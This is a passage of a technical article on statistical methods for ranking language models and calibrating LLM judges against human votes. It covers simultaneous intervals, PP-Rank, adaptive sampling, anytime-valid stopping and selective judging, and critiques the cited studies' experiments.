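When the ellipsoid misses the true win rates, it usually still causes no false certification. Suppose 12 systems are equally good, which is the worst case for false orderings. The ellipsoid then requires a gap of 4.59 standard errors to certify an order for any of the 66 pairs. The probability that even one pair passes by chance is at most about 0.03%, although the user allowed 5%. This unused error allowance makes the rank sets wider than they need to be.

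### Ellipsoid or pairwise intervals

The ellipsoid is more conservative than a ranking requires because it covers every weighted combination of win rates at once, such as the average of A and B minus C, while ranks depend only on differences between pairs. The proof also works with any set of pairwise intervals that are all correct simultaneously with probability 1 − α.

The simplest such method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error level equally among the tests. With three pairs and α = 0.05, each test has a level of 0.0167, and the required gap falls from 2.80 to 2.39 standard errors. In the running example that is 0.057, so A's lead of 0.06 is now enough to separate the top two systems, which were tied before on the same data. The three systems get ranks 1, 2 and 3.

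Sargent and colleagues use a slightly sharper correction. They use the estimated covariance matrix to find the distribution of the largest standardised error among all pairs, which can be done by simulating many random error vectors. They then use the 95th percentile of that distribution as the multiplier for every pair. Unlike Bonferroni, this correction accounts for errors in different pairs being correlated. They apply it to Bradley-Terry scores, but it also works for win rates.

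The ellipsoid also allows a small improvement. Adding the same amount to every win rate doesn't change the ranking, so the comparison needs only k − 1 degrees of freedom. This version is called Scheffé's method.

| Method | Multiplier, 3 systems | Gap needed in the example | Chance of certifying A over B | Multiplier, 12 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid, k degrees of freedom | 2.80 | 0.067 | 38% | 4.59 |
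| Ellipsoid, k − 1 degrees of freedom | 2.45 | 0.059 | 52% | 4.44 |
| Bonferroni | 2.39 | 0.057 | 54% | 3.37 |
| Largest error among pairs | 2.34 | 0.056 | 56% | 3.27 |

The fourth column gives the power over repeated samples of 1,950 votes when A's true lead is 0.06. The figures in the last row assume that every pair is equally well measured.

With three systems, the choice matters only in close cases. It matters much more in longer rankings, because the ellipsoid's multiplier grows roughly with the square root of the number of systems, while the pairwise multipliers grow very slowly. The data needed to detect a given gap is proportional to the square of the multiplier, so the ellipsoid needs (4.59/3.37)² ≈ 1.85 times as much data as Bonferroni with 12 systems, and about 2.9 times as much with 30.

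A planning formula turns this into votes. If n votes are spread evenly over all pairs of k closely matched systems, with no ties, the standard error of a difference between two win rates is about

√(k² / (4n(k − 1)))

To certify an observed gap of 0.06 among 12 systems, an evaluator needs about 19,100 human votes with the ellipsoid method and 10,300 with Bonferroni. Adding a judge with a correlation of 0.6 to the ellipsoid method would reduce its requirement to about 12,200. Switching from the ellipsoid to Bonferroni thus saves more human votes than adding a fairly good judge, and it adds no expense. Doing both reduces the requirement to 6,600.

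Chatzi and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier methods, which estimate each item separately and then have to correct for multiple comparisons. Estimating the win rates jointly has the advantage of giving the correct standard error for each difference. But an evaluator can keep the joint estimates and covariance matrix and still apply a pairwise correction. The ellipsoid seems unnecessary for the final step unless the evaluator also wants to make claims about combinations of systems.

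### Paying for a finite-sample guarantee

Both the ellipsoid and the pairwise corrections in the table rely on the estimates being approximately normal. The approximation has to be good far out in the tails, since a multiplier of 3.37 corresponds to a probability of less than 1 in 1,000. With few votes per system, nobody knows how accurate the approximation is in the tails. Chatzi and colleagues list a finite-sample guarantee as a goal for future work.

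An evaluator who needs a finite-sample guarantee now can get it from human votes alone by using wider intervals in the same count. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of an average of independent, bounded values at any sample size. If the 1,950 votes in the running example are independent and each pair gets exactly 650, the inequality with a Bonferroni correction requires a gap of 0.074, which leaves A and B tied again. Lowering the required gap to the normal approximation's 0.057 would take about 1.7 times as many votes.

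A judge doesn't help with this bound, because Hoeffding's inequality depends on the range of the values rather than their variance, and subtracting λ times the judge's verdict from a vote widens the range from 1 to 1 + λ. To benefit from the judge at a finite sample size, an evaluator would need a bound that also depends on the variance. Such bounds exist, but their extra terms can outweigh the benefit when labels are scarce.

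### Results on models from 2023 and 2024

Chatzi and colleagues tested their method on 14,947 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The 12 systems ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 1 down to small open models such as Alpaca 13B. GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 served as judges. Each of 1,000 runs used human verdicts on 990 comparisons, an average of 15 for each of the 66 pairs of systems, and judge verdicts on all 14,947. They compared the resulting rank sets with those built from all the human votes.

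With GPT-4's verdicts alone, 7 systems had a most likely position that differed from the benchmark. The correction reduced this number to 3. The rank sets based only on GPT-4's verdicts were also narrower, so they suggested more certainty even though they were wrong more often.

Most of this improvement probably came from the human votes. The number of mismatches fell to 3 whichever judge the method used, including GPT-3.5, the weakest. Chatzi and colleagues also found no significant difference in the uncertainty about positions between the corrected rankings and the ranking based on 990 human votes alone. When they varied α and compared the average size of the rank sets with how well the sets matched the benchmark, using GPT-4 or Claude 3 improved on the human-only baseline, but using GPT-3.5 did not. Increasing the number of human labels from 66 to 2,970 improved the results quickly at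 first and then more slowly.

The true human ranking is unknown in these data, so the results don't measure coverage directly. The main measure was how often a method's rank sets overlapped with the benchmark's for all 12 systems. This test is lenient because a set of 1–6 overlaps with a benchmark set of 6–8 even though it omits two of the benchmark's three positions. Chatzi and colleagues also tried a stricter measure, which required every rank set to contain the benchmark's set. They report that they adopted the lenient measure because the stricter one was very low for all methods and didn't clearly separate the human-only and corrected versions.

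The low scores on the strict measure are surprising. With 990 votes instead of 14,947, the gap needed for certification should be nearly four times as large, so the rank sets should be much wider and usually contain the benchmark's. If both had come from correctly scaled ellipsoids at α = 0.05, the formulas above imply containment in more than 98% of runs. By the planning formula, the smallest gap that can be certified with 990 human votes is about 0.26 with the ellipsoid, or 0.19 with Bonferroni, so two systems with win rates of 0.60 and 0.40 would remain tied under the ellipsoid.

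The printed covariance formula would produce standard errors that are too small, which could explain the discrepancy. With 12 systems, a method using this formula would declare one of two equally good systems better about 44% of the time. If the experiments used it, the rank sets did not have the stated 95% coverage. The estimated win rates would still be correct, and so would λ, because it is a ratio in which the error cancels. The comparison between judge-only and corrected rankings would therefore still be informative, but the sizes of the rank sets would not.

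The experiment is useful mainly as evidence that a judge widely used at the time could put most systems in the wrong position, and that a modest number of human votes could correct much of the error.

### Coverage in simulation

To measure coverage directly, Chatzi and colleagues also simulated eight systems with known win rates. They created three judges by adding random errors to these win rates and then rescaling them. The errors, in either direction, were up to 0.05 for one judge, 0.1 for another and 0.3 for the third. They ran the simulation 300 times, with 50,000 comparisons in each run and a target of 90% coverage.

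| Largest error in the judge's win rates | Coverage of judge-only rank sets |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 0% |

The best judge fails because of the amount of data. With 50,000 comparisons, a gap of roughly 0.02 between two win rates is enough for certification, but errors of up to 0.05 in each win rate can shift the gap by as much as 0.10, so the procedure certifies false orders. The exact percentages depend on how far apart the simulated systems were and on the assumption that the judge's errors were unrelated across systems, so they don't estimate how often real judge-only rankings fail.

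When rank sets were built with human labels, coverage rose with the number of labels and was higher when the judge was closer to people. Chatzi and colleagues describe this as consistent with their theorem, which guarantees coverage only in the limit. The corrected point rankings also moved closer to the true order with more human labels, and adding a judge brought them closer still.

The dependence on sample size is more concerning than that description suggests. For eight systems and α = 0.1, a correctly scaled ellipsoid requires a gap of 3.66 standard errors to rank one system above another. Even if all eight were tied, it would produce a false order less than 1% of the time at any sample size, as long as the normal approximation held. Coverage should therefore have been above 99% even at the smallest sample sizes, however good or bad the judge. Either the approximation was poor at the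 smaller sample sizes or the standard errors were too small, and the printed formula would make them four times too small for eight systems. Anyone who wants to rely on the method should repeat the simulation with the covariance calculated from each system's own count and with the number of human labels their study will have.

### How wide rank sets remain

Rank sets can stay wide even with very many voters. Sargent and colleagues report that on Arena's October 2026 mathematics leaderboard, the top model could hold any position from 1st to 29th, and the rank sets of the top five models contained 27 positions on average. The data show that the leading model is better than everything below 29th place, which might be enough for someone drawing up a shortlist, but they don't show which of the top 29 is best.

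Arena reports such a range for each model as its "rank spread", based on the confidence intervals of all the models. If Arena uses ordinary 95% intervals and orders two models only when their intervals don't overlap, it needs a gap of at most about 2.8 standard errors to order them. Ranking 30 models with simultaneous coverage requires a gap of about 3.9 standard errors under Bonferroni and 6.6 with the ellipsoid. The range of 1 to 29 is therefore probably narrower than it would be with a guarantee for the whole leaderboard.

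Sets this wide are unsurprising when many models have similar win rates. If 30 closely matched models share the votes evenly, certifying an observed gap of 0.05 with a Bonferroni correction takes about 46,000 human votes, and a gap of 0.02 takes about 290,000. A judge with a correlation of 0.6 would reduce these numbers to about 30,000 and 185,000. An even split also gives pairs whose order is soon clear as many votes as the close pairs that keep the rank sets wide.

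## Choosing which comparisons humans judge

An evaluator can narrow the rank sets faster by asking people mainly about comparisons that could still change the conclusion. Suppose A and B lead a field of 12 closely matched systems, and the only open question is which of the two is better. The gap between their win rates depends only on the 21 of 66 pairs that include A or B. If the evaluator collects votes only on those 21 pairs, and compares A with B twice as often as any other pair, they need less than a third of the votes that an even split across all 66 pairs would need for the same precision.

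Nobody knows at the start which systems will be closely matched, so platforms use *adaptive sampling*, adjusting their choice of pairs as votes come in. Sargent and colleagues give other reasons for it: a platform may want to evaluate a newly released model quickly or show strong models more often to keep users satisfied, and some models cost far more to run than others.

### How uneven sampling misleads

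When some pairs get more votes than others, a table of raw win shares can put the wrong system first, as the first section showed. An evaluator can fix this by estimating the win share for each pair separately and weighting the pairs equally. But this isn't enough when the choice of pair depends on earlier votes or on the prompt.

Suppose a platform collects one vote on A against B, and asks for a second only if A wins the first. People prefer A 54% of the time, but A's share of the votes averages 42%, because the platform rechecks A's wins and not its losses. A platform that stops showing systems after a poor start creates the same bias on a larger scale.

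If a platform's choice of which pair to show depends on the prompt, that can reverse the result no matter how many votes the platform collects. In the next example, half of 1,000 prompts are about coding and half are ordinary chat. People prefer A on coding and B on chat, and the platform shows this pair mostly on chat prompts.

| Prompts | Share who prefer A | Probability of showing A and B | Votes | Votes for A | Votes for A ÷ probability |
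|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 coding | 64% | 0.1 | 50 | 32 | 320 |
| 500 chat | 44% | 0.9 | 450 | 198 | 220 |
| All 1,000 | 54% | – | 500 | 230 | 540 |

A wins 230 of the 500 votes, or 46%, so B appears to be better. *Inverse-probability weighting* divides each vote by the probability with which the platform chose that pair for that prompt. Each coding vote then counts ten times and each chat vote about 1.1 times. A's weighted total is 540 out of 1,000 prompts, which gives the correct 54%.

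The method also corrects for dependence on earlier votes, as long as the platform records the probability it used each time. It can't correct for a probability of zero. For example, if the platform never asks for a second vote after a loss, weighting can't replace the missing votes.

Large weights make an estimate less precise. In the example, dividing by the total weight is more precise than dividing by 1,000, and it gives a standard error of about 0.037. The 500 votes are about as informative as 185 votes spread evenly over the prompts, because the result depends heavily on the 50 coding votes.

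### Adding a judge to adaptively collected votes

PP-Rank, the method of Sargent and colleagues, combines this weighting with PPI. On each of T rounds, a user submits a prompt, the platform picks a pair of systems with a known probability π, and the user votes. The platform also has N more prompts on which only the judge compares the systems.

To fit Bradley-Terry scores, PP-Rank starts from the gap between a result and the probability that the scores predict for it. Let g(y) be that gap when the result is y, added to the total of the first system in the pair and subtracted from the total of the second. With human votes alone, the right scores are those at which every system's weighted total is zero, so that it wins as often as its score predicts. With a judge, the equation becomes

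(average over the N prompts of the sum over all pairs of λₐ g(judge)) + (average over the T votes of [g(human) − λₐ g(judge)] / π) = 0

where λₐ is the judge's weight for pair a. As in ordinary PPI, the two judge terms cancel on average, whatever the judge's errors. The sum over all pairs means that every system has to answer every extra prompt. With ten systems and 30,000 prompts, that is 300,000 answers to generate.

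Giving each pair its own weight helps in two ways. First, the judge may predict votes well for one pair and badly for another, so a single weight may suit neither. Second, the platform may show some pairs so rarely that each vote on them is multiplied by a very large factor. Subtracting a good prediction from those votes before multiplying them reduces the noise that this factor amplifies.

Sargent and colleagues derive the weights that minimise the sum of the score estimates' large-sample variances, and show how to estimate them from the data. Using the judge therefore can't increase that sum in large samples, but it might make the estimate of a particular difference, such as A's lead over B, less precise.

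The guarantee requires the platform to choose each pair before it sees the vote and to always give every pair some minimum probability of selection. The selection probabilities must also converge over time. Platforms control their own sampling rule, so they can meet these conditions by design. The guarantee also assumes that prompts and preferences come from one unchanging population, which platforms have less control over.

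PP-Rank then builds simultaneous intervals for the differences between scores and turns them into rank sets and top-k claims, as the previous section described. It also certifies that a system is outside the top k if its best possible rank is worse than k. In the earlier table of five invented systems, PP-Rank would certify P, Q and R as the top three and exclude S and T, even though Q's position relative to P and R is still undetermined.

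### Why people must keep judging every pair

Sargent and colleagues prove that phasing out human votes on a pair once a platform trusts the judge there can slow the estimation of human preference on that pair. Suppose each vote on the pair favours the first system with some fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. If the probability of showing the pair falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimator of that preference can have an error that shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√T.

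If the platform shows a pair with probability 1/√t on round t, its estimate for that pair still converges to the right value, but more slowly than it would with a constant probability. The pair has about 200 votes after 10,000 rounds and about 2,000 after a million. Over that span the error falls from 0.035 to 0.011, a factor of about 3, whereas a constant probability would reduce it by a factor of 10.

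Only a judge that reproduced every individual vote exactly could make up for the missing ones, and human disagreement rules that out.

### PP-Rank in simulation

Sargent and colleagues tested the method on about 64,000 prompts with answers from ten LLMs. Their judge averages the scores of ten LLM judges. They simulated the human votes with a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, which scores each answer. The answer with the higher score wins the vote, or the vote is a tie if the scores are close. Each trial used 10,000 votes and 30,000 judge-only prompts.

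In one experiment, the aim was to certify which of ten systems was best and that the other nine were not. With human votes alone, spread evenly across pairs, this succeeded in 38% of 200 trials. The rate rose to 52% when 90% of the votes went to pairs including a system that could still be the best, and to 74% when the judge's verdicts were also added. The change in sampling provided more than a third of the total gain at no extra cost.

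A second experiment used a "greedy" rule that assigned 90% of the votes to pairs among the five leading systems and the other 10% to pairs chosen at random.

| Greedy sampling | Human votes only, weighted | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of scores | 0.0112 | 0.0072 |
| Average width of intervals | 0.341 | 0.276 |
| Average width of rank sets | 2.07 | 1.87 |
| Estimated ranking exactly right | 28.6% | 35.7% |

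Mean squared error fell by 35.6%, about as much as it would with 55% more human votes. The rank sets shrank by only 10%, because a more precise estimate changes a rank set only when it settles the order of another pair.

The gains with real voters would probably be smaller. The reward model always gives the same result for the same two answers, so the simulation leaves out the disagreement between people that limits how well any judge can predict votes. The experiments also used one judge weight for all pairs, so they don't show how much separate weights would help.

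The evidence on coverage is more convincing because it depends less on how well the judge predicts votes. The next table gives the lowest coverage among intervals for the 45 differences between scores, with a target of 0.90.

| Sampling rule | Human votes, unweighted | Human votes, weighted | Judge only | PPI++ | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Favours pairs with close scores | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
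| Arena's 2024 rule | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

A minimum coverage of 0.88 is acceptable because, with 45 differences and 1,000 trials, a method with exactly 90% coverage would typically show a minimum of about that size. PPI++ failed under three of the four rules, although it corrects for the judge's errors. It probably did worse than unweighted human votes because it measured the judge's bias mainly on the pairs the rule sampled most often, then applied the resulting correction to all pairs. Arena's 2024 rule did little harm because it spreads votes almost evenly.

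Sargent and colleagues also used the judge to reduce spending on expensive models. Human votes on random pairs keep the estimates reliable, but collecting them requires running the platform's most expensive models. With a good judge, the platform can choose pairs at random less often and get the same precision. Sargent and colleagues simulated four models priced from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens, with synthetic votes and judges of varying quality.

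| Judge's correlation with the true preference probabilities | Saving in the cost of running models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

The saving falls quickly as the judge gets worse. It applies only to the cost of running models, because every version of the experiment used the same 5,000 votes.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

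PP-Rank's guarantee holds when the evaluator fixes the number of votes in advance. Many evaluators would rather watch the leaderboard and stop when the order looks clear, but ordinary confidence intervals are not valid when used this way. If A and B are tied and the evaluator checks a 95% interval after each of ten equal batches, the evaluator has about a 19% chance of wrongly declaring one system better at least once, and this chance approaches 100% as the voting and checking continue.

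One solution, which can be used with PP-Rank, is to plan a few checks and divide the error level among them. With five checks at 1% each, the multiplier for a single difference rises from 1.96 to 2.58. A study that runs to its last check then needs about 49% more votes for the same power, though another study may end much earlier.

An *anytime-valid* rule lets an evaluator check the votes any number of times. Suppose an evaluator starts with a balance of 1 and bets 8% of it on A before each vote, at even odds. A vote for A multiplies the balance by 1.08, and a vote for B multiplies it by 0.92. If people are evenly split, the expected balance stays at 1, and by *Ville's inequality* the probability that the balance ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. An evaluator who declares A better when the balance reaches 40 will be wrong at most 2.5% of the time, however often they check. Adding a matching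 bet on B raises this limit to 5%.

If people prefer A 54% of the time, the balance takes about 1,150 votes on average to reach 40. This is close to the 1,200 votes that a fixed-size study needs for 80% power. But the 1,150 figure assumes a stake of 8%, which is ideal for a 54–46 split, and the evaluator doesn't know the split in advance. Spreading the initial balance over several stakes protects against a bad guess but takes some extra votes.

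Running such a test for every possible value of a win rate gives a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value. The evaluator can stop at any time and use the latest interval. The bets also remain fair when earlier votes determine which pair is judged next.

### Finding one best item with selective audits

Someone who needs only the best system can combine anytime-valid stopping with selective human review. In Ao and colleagues' service-design problem, the manager sees the judge's score for each case, then decides whether to pay for a human audit. The judge's scores alone can't guarantee the right choice, and adding audits doesn't help if the manager simply averages them.

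Suppose the manager audits every case the judge scores above 0.5 and a random 10% of the rest. The judge's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both options.

| | Mean human score, judge above 0.5 | Mean human score, judge below 0.5 | True mean | Mean of audited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Option 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.32 |

Ao and colleagues prove that audited cases can make the worse of two options look better by a wide margin, no matter how many cases are audited. More audits then only reinforce the error. The same risk arises when a team asks people to review only the cases its judge is unsure about.

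Inverse-probability weighting solves this problem too. Let F be the judge's score, Y the human score and π the probability of an audit. The estimate for an option is the average over all its cases of

F + (Y − F)/π if a person audits the case, and F alone if not

In the example, each audit of a low-scoring case counts ten times, and the estimates return to 0.50 and 0.625.

The selection procedure, PP-LUCB, first evaluates every option once. It then calculates a corrected mean and a confidence sequence for each, and identifies the leader and the challenger, which is the rival with the highest upper limit. If the leader's lower limit is above every other option's upper limit, the procedure stops and selects the leader. Otherwise it runs the leader and the challenger on new cases, scores them with the judge, and decides at random, with a recorded probability, whether to request each audit. It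 also occasionally runs every option again, so that unlucky early results can't permanently exclude one. If there is a single best option, the procedure eventually stops, and it selects that option with probability at least 1 − δ.

This guarantee makes no assumptions about the judge's errors and holds in finite samples, but it requires a lot of human review. In the running example of three systems, with an error rate of 5% and A leading B by 0.06, the tightest formula in the paper requires people to review about 6,800 cases for each of the two leaders if they review every case. If they review a random 10%, the judge has to score about 2.7 million cases for each leader, and people have to review about 270,000 of them. Selective auditing is meant to reduce human work, but under this guarantee it increases it, because the intervals allow for the largest value that a weighted audit could take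 and don't narrow when the judge turns out to be accurate.

Ao and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals are conservative. In one of their tests, with four options, the intervals contained the true values in all 1,000 runs, but no run stopped within 2,000 rounds. To benefit from the judge, the procedure would need intervals that adapt to the observed variance, as we saw with Hoeffding's inequality in the previous section.

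An earlier version of the paper reported much lower costs, but its simulations seem to have used a less strict stopping rule than the one in the theorem. Ao and colleagues simulated four options whose best two differed by 0.1, with a judge call costing 1 unit and an audit 20. The average total cost was 1,552 units with a uniform audit rate and 809 when audits went mainly to cases where the judge was unreliable. A cost of 1,552 units allows at most 1,552 evaluations, whereas the intervals printed in that version would require more than 35,000 evaluations of the two closest options, even if people audited every case.

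The principle behind that audit rule is still sound. For a given number of audits, the estimate is most precise when the audit probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared gap between the judge's score and the human one. In an example from Ao and colleagues, two types of case are equally common, and the gap has a variance of 0.25 in one and 0.05 in the other. The best rule is to audit the noisier type 2.24 times as often. By the variance formula, this reduces the variance of the correction by about 13% compared with uniform auditing, which is a useful gain.

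Human audits also take time, and leaving out the unfinished ones would bias the estimate if difficult cases take longer. The delayed-feedback version of PP-LUCB instead widens each interval on both sides by the number of pending audits divided by the minimum audit probability times the number of cases. With 50 audits pending, a minimum audit probability of 0.1 and 10,000 cases, that adds 0.05 to each side, almost as much as A's lead over B.

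### When one human label scores several systems

Larger savings are possible when one human label can score several systems at once. In one experiment by Ao and colleagues, four combinations of model and prompt classified 385 customer queries to a bank, and the aim was to find one whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best. Labeling a query with its correct category shows which of the four classified it correctly.

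| Choice of queries to label | Average labels needed |
|---|---|
| At random from all 385 | 222 |
| At random from the 47 on which predictions differ | 28 |
| Adaptively within those 47 | 24 |

The four combinations gave the same prediction on the other 338 queries, so labelling those could not affect the comparison. Skipping them accounts for most of the saving and doesn't require trusting any judge. Choosing adaptively among the remaining queries saves little more.

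A preference vote contains less information because it applies only to the two answers compared. An evaluator can still skip prompts on which two systems give identical answers and count them as ties. This could save many votes when the systems are versions of the same product, but otherwise the savings may be small. When Ao and colleagues applied their approach to pairwise human judgments from MT-Bench, using the judge reduced the cost by 3.06% compared with human labels alone.

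They also give a procedure that chooses systems and audits jointly, and prove that its cost approaches the lowest possible as the permitted error rate falls towards zero. The procedure requires the evaluator to list in advance a finite set of probability models, one of which must be exactly true. Few people who compare LLMs could write such a list. Even when the list was correct, a simpler rule that ran every option on every case was slightly cheaper at an error rate of 5%.

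### Certifying how much a proxy helps

Ma and colleagues obtain larger savings by assuming more. In their setting, every costly observation X of an option comes with a cheap proxy score Z. The two follow a joint normal distribution, each with a variance of 1. The proxy's mean m for each option is known from plentiful offline data, but its correlation ρ with X is not. The adjusted observation

X − β(Z − m)

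has the same mean as X for any β, because Z − m averages zero. As with the judge's weight in PPI, the best β depends on the correlation. Here it is ρ itself, which lowers the variance from 1 to 1 − ρ².

The procedure must estimate ρ while deciding how many observations to collect. If ρ is 0.6 but the early data give an estimate of 0.7, the procedure estimates the remaining variance as 0.51 instead of 0.64 and collects about 20% too few observations. It may then discard the best option on too little evidence. Using a cautious lower limit on ρ would guard against this but collect more observations than necessary, especially when the proxy is very good and the remaining variance is close to zero.

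The PROBE algorithm avoids the problem by putting an upper limit on the remaining variance directly. It fits a straight line that predicts X from Z and estimates the remaining variance from the scatter around the line. For normal data, the ratio of estimated to true variance follows a chi-squared distribution that doesn't depend on ρ, so the limit is equally reliable for good and bad proxies.

PROBE then works in rounds. In each round, it halves the target error, collects enough new observations to meet that target given the current variance limit, and drops every option that trails the leader by more than the target. The limit always comes from earlier rounds, so a batch that has low variance by chance can't make its own estimates look more precise than they are.

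Ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, the number of observations is

(1 + κ)(1 − ρ²)/Δ² for each option, plus a calibration cost of 1/κ²

where Δ is the option's distance from the best, and κ is how far the variance limit may exceed the true value. For three options and an error rate of 5%, the initial calibration takes 398 observations per option at κ = 1 and nearly 40,000 at κ = 0.1. In simulations with eight options, this overhead made the proxy worse than useless when ρ was zero, and the proxy reduced the total only from a correlation of about 0.4 upwards. The proxy's means in these simulations ranked the options in exactly the wrong order, which did no harm.

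Ma and colleagues also compared two pricing rules for car loans, using real applications but simulated customer decisions. The proxy predicted whether each applicant would accept the offer.

| Proxy | Average ρ² over the two rules | Observations needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 105,200 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted with examples | 0.04 | 101,700 | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted with examples | 0.09 | 95,600 | 9.1% |
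| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on past applications | 0.51 | 52,000 | 50.5% |
| TabPFN, a model for tabular data | 0.63 | 40,600 | 61.4% |

The savings are close to ρ² in every row, as the theory predicts. Fine-tuning on past outcomes mattered far more than the choice of LLM. A team with a large archive of human votes may therefore gain more by training a small judge on it than by paying for a stronger general-purpose model, though human disagreement limits the gain.

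The percentages are relative to a very high starting point. PROBE's elimination thresholds imply that the two pricing rules were at least about an eighth of a standard deviation apart. An ordinary fixed-size test can detect that gap with 80% power from about 1,000 observations of each rule, whereas PROBE used about 20,000 of each even with its best proxy.

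## Accepting individual judgments and outputs at a stated error rate

A ranking uses the judge's verdicts only in aggregate, so a small human sample can correct their average. That correction doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. This matters when a team uses individual verdicts to filter training examples or to choose which of two answers to send a customer, because each wrong verdict does some harm.

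*Selective judging*, Jung and colleagues' approach from the first section, accepts only verdicts whose confidence passes a calibrated threshold and can leave the rest to people. A judge that always abstained would satisfy any error limit, so power here is measured by the share of cases in which a verdict is accepted.

### Testing thresholds from the strictest down

To keep disagreement on the accepted cases at or below α, with probability at least 1 − δ, the user lists some thresholds in advance and tests them in order, starting with the strictest. At each threshold, let n be the number of calibration cases that the judge would accept, and k the number of those on which it disagrees with people. If the true disagreement rate is R, then k follows a binomial distribution, which gives an upper bound on R:

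R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

If R⁺ is at most α, the threshold passes and the user tries the next one. The user stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. The next table shows an invented example with a limit of 10% and 95% confidence (α = 0.10, δ = 0.05).

| Confidence threshold | Accepted cases | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
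|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 7.7% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 140 | 5 | 3.6% | 7.4% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 8.3% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 260 | 21 | 8.1% | 11.4% | Fail |

The user keeps the threshold of 0.85. At 0.80 the observed disagreement rate is still below the limit, but a judge with a true rate of 10% would produce 21 or fewer disagreements in 260 cases about 18% of the time. For 95% confidence that chance can be at most 5%, which requires 17 or fewer disagreements.

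Even with no disagreements, a threshold needs at least 29 accepted cases to pass a 10% limit and 59 to pass a 5% limit. If the strictest threshold, which comes first on the list, accepts fewer than that, the procedure fails immediately and accepts nothing. A separate sample of cases without human labels is enough to estimate how many cases each threshold will accept, which helps in choosing the first one.

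### Simulated annotators and cheaper judges

Jung and colleagues found that the probability a judge assigns to its own verdict, the obvious measure of confidence, is far too high. For GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions with human preferences between answers, the average gap between this probability and actual agreement with humans was 0.217. Their alternative, *simulated annotators*, prompts the judge several times, each time with a few example preferences from a different human annotator, and uses the winning answer's average probability as the confidence. With five annotators and five examples each, the gap fell to 0.095. For Mistral-7B, a much weaker judge, it fell from 0.374 to 0.075.

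Most of the gain probably comes from averaging over varied prompts, rather than from imitating different people as the name suggests. When Jung and colleagues assigned the example preferences at random, GPT-4's gap on AlpacaEval was still only 0.113. Real preferences helped more on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, where the gap was 0.196 with the plain probability, 0.079 with random examples and 0.039 with real ones.

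Better confidence estimates also make weak judges usable, because a judge that is often wrong can still be reliable when its confidence is high. In *Cascaded Selective Evaluation*, a cheap judge evaluates every case first, and those that fall below its confidence threshold go to a stronger judge. Each judge's threshold is calibrated on the cases that earlier judges left undecided. With three judges, the test that sets each threshold uses an error level of δ/3, so the chance that any of the three thresholds lets the disagreement rate exceed the limit is at most δ. The disagreement rate over all accepted cases is a weighted average of the judges' separate rates, so it stays within the limit if each of them does.

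The next table gives results for a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with δ = 0.1. Each row is an average over 1,000 random splits into calibration and test cases.

| Data | Limit on disagreement | Cases accepted | Runs that met the limit | Share of accepted verdicts from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 10% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 15% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |
| Auto-J (includes ties) | 20% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% |

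The binomial bound only slightly reduces the number of cases accepted. Jung and colleagues also tried choosing the loosest threshold at which the observed disagreement was below the limit, without the bound. With GPT-4 on TL;DR, this accepted 57.7% of cases, only two percentage points more than the cascade, but it met the limit in 47.5% of runs. This is about what we should expect, since an estimate right at the limit is too low roughly half the time.

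The cascade can also save money. With a 20% limit on Chatbot Arena and one simulated annotator per judge, it accepted 77.6% of cases at 21.5% of the cost of asking GPT-4 about all of them. At the 15% limit, the full version with five simulated annotators accepted 63.2% of cases at 2.8 times the cost of a single GPT-4 query per case, whereas the version with one accepted 60.9% at 0.66 times the GPT-4 cost.

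All of these judges are now old, and a stronger judge would probably accept more cases. But disagreement among people limits acceptance, just as it limits the savings from PPI. Jung and colleagues collected three to five votes on each of 600 Arena cases. On average, 90.2% of voters sided with the majority on cases that the cascade accepted at a 10% limit, compared with 81.5% on cases where it abstained. If the calibration labels are single votes, even a judge that always sided with the majority would disagree with about 10% of the votes on the accepted cases. A 5% limit would then confine the judge to cases on which people are almost unanimous.

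### Does disagreement have to fall as confidence rises?

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, object that this method relies on an assumption that often fails. Jung and colleagues justify testing the thresholds in order by describing disagreement as "near-monotonic", meaning that it tends to rise as the threshold falls. Jin and colleagues show that with Llama3-8B as the judge on Chatbot Arena, a stricter threshold on simulated-annotator confidence didn't always bring higher agreement with people.

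The guarantee doesn't need this assumption, and the published proof never uses it. The proof has a different gap, though. It shows that R⁺ is a valid bound at any threshold fixed in advance, but then applies the bound to a threshold chosen using the data.

The order of testing closes that gap. A threshold is bad if its true disagreement rate exceeds α. The position of the first bad threshold on the user's list depends only on the list and the true rates, not on the calibration data. The procedure can select a bad threshold only if this first one passes its test. That would require the upper bound to fall below the true rate, which happens with probability at most δ. The argument holds however disagreement varies with the threshold, and for any measure of confidence that the user fixes before seeing the calibration labels.

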